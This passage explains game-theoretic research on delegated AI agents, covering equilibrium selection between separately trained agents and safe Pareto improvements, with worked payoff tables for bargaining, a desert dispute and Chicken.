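Stastny and colleagues trained LOLA agents separately and then paired them. The agents cooperated in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which has one obvious cooperative outcome. In the uneven game, training runs had led to different efficient equilibria, so agents from different runs often failed to coordinate. Agents that explicitly maximised a measure of welfare and punished partners who deviated had a similar problem. Their performance fell slightly when separately trained agents used the same measure, and much more when they used different ones. In a more complex game, some agents punished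 partners who were only following a different impartial principle.

Their remedy is an agent with a list of acceptable principles. If its partner appears to follow a different principle, the agent picks again from its list, and it punishes only behaviour that fits none of them. In the uneven game, coordination failed only when the two agents' lists had nothing in common. But this flexibility can be exploited, because an agent that accepts either principle gives way to one that accepts only its designer's favourite.

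Suppose Ann's designer prefers B, Bob's designer prefers S, and two flexible agents reach each equilibrium half the time. Ignoring the rounds that agents lose while adjusting, the designers face this game:

| | Bob's agent insists on S | Bob's agent is flexible |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann's agent insists on B** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **Ann's agent is flexible** | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

Each designer prefers an insistent agent if the other's agent is flexible, and a flexible agent if the other's agent insists. The game therefore has two strict equilibria. The designers prefer different ones, so neither equilibrium payoff-dominates the other. Neither risk-dominates the other, because the products of the deviation losses are equal (1 × 1 and 2 × 0.5). In the mixed equilibrium, each designer chooses an insistent agent with probability 1/3, and the agents fail to coordinate one time in nine. A designer who publishes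 an insistent agent first would get their preferred equilibrium, but if both designers hurry, they may commit before seeing each other's choice.

Stastny and colleagues assume that each agent knows the other's rewards and that designers can list the relevant principles in advance. Real designers may have reasons to misreport what they want and may disagree about facts as well as fairness.

### Improving every equilibrium at once

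*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) looks for agreements that don't require anyone to predict or select an equilibrium. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the game that leaves every player at least as well off as in the original, however their representatives would have played it.

In their example, two countries each send a representative to decide whether to demand a piece of desert. Arming is always better for a country than not arming, so by default both do. The payoffs are then as follows:

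| | Demand | Refrain |
|---|---|---|
| **Demand** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Refrain** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both demand the desert, they go to war. The countries could instead tell their representatives to stay unarmed and to treat a clash between unarmed demands as being just as bad as war. Each instruction applies only if the other country gives the same one. The representatives then face a game with the same payoffs as in the table, so they should make the same choices. The only difference is that if both demand the desert, the result is a harmless dispute worth 1 to each country instead of a war.

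If each representative demands the desert with probability 1/4, as in the symmetric equilibrium, war breaks out one time in 16 and each country averages 0.75. The new instructions raise that average to 1. Neither country needs to know these probabilities, because the new instructions leave both at least as well off in every case. In the stag hunt, designers who can make binding agreements don't need such a device, because hunting stag together gives each hunter at least as much as any other outcome.

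The argument assumes that representatives never choose strictly dominated actions and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption is weaker than Harsanyi and Selten's claim that structure determines the solution, because it doesn't specify the solution. It may still fail, because people and language models respond to labels and wording, and a representative may be bolder if it knows that the war is imaginary. If it treated the unarmed clash as harmless, it would demand the desert whatever the other representative did. The countries must therefore be able to check what their representatives are trying to achieve, which is difficult with a neural network.

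Later work relaxes some of these requirements. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) uses promises that others can later see have been broken. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) has each side submit a program that can renegotiate. If the programs' default choices would produce an inefficient result, the programs switch to one that is better for both sides.

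In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) avoid imaginary payoffs by having players commit to actions and payments that depend on symbolic tokens, and then choose the tokens. In one game of Chicken, in which two players each dare or swerve, this changes every payoff v to 0.5v + 2.5. When both dare, each gets −2 instead of −9, and a player who swerves while the other dares gets 3 instead of 1. Nobody does worse, and the players' real incentives keep the same structure.

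They also show how players can benefit from an outsider's willingness to bet. In another version of Chicken, the players' total payoff is −18 if both dare and 6 otherwise. The players commit to a safe outcome even when both tokens are "dare", and promise the outsider the resulting gain of 24. Each player still ends up with −9 when both tokens are "dare", so the incentives don't change. An outsider who thinks each player will dare with probability 1/6 values the promise at 24/36, or 2/3. The players share whatever the outsider pays, so they gain in every case, while the outsider takes the risk.

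Requiring agreements to be safe rules out some that would be better for both players on average. Suppose two players are equally likely to end up with 4 and 0 or with 0 and 4, so each averages 2. An agreement that gives both 3 for certain is better on average, but it isn't a safe improvement, because whichever player would have received 4 gets less. Players who are both confident of getting 4 would refuse it.

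A game can also have several safe improvements, and the designers may disagree about which to use. In the desert example, an unarmed clash might lead either to a compromise or to a peaceful takeover by one country. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that this is another selection problem, and suggest that a designer could agree to any safe improvement the other side demands, as long as no further safe improvement on it is possible. Like Stastny's flexible agents, such a designer may get the smaller share of the gain, but can't end up worse off than under the original instructions. If every designer is this accommodating, they still need a rule for choosing an improvement.

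Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested different kinds of agreement on 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Allowing payments between the players made safe improvements much more common. It also tended to make agreement harder, because the players could then divide the same gain in many ways.
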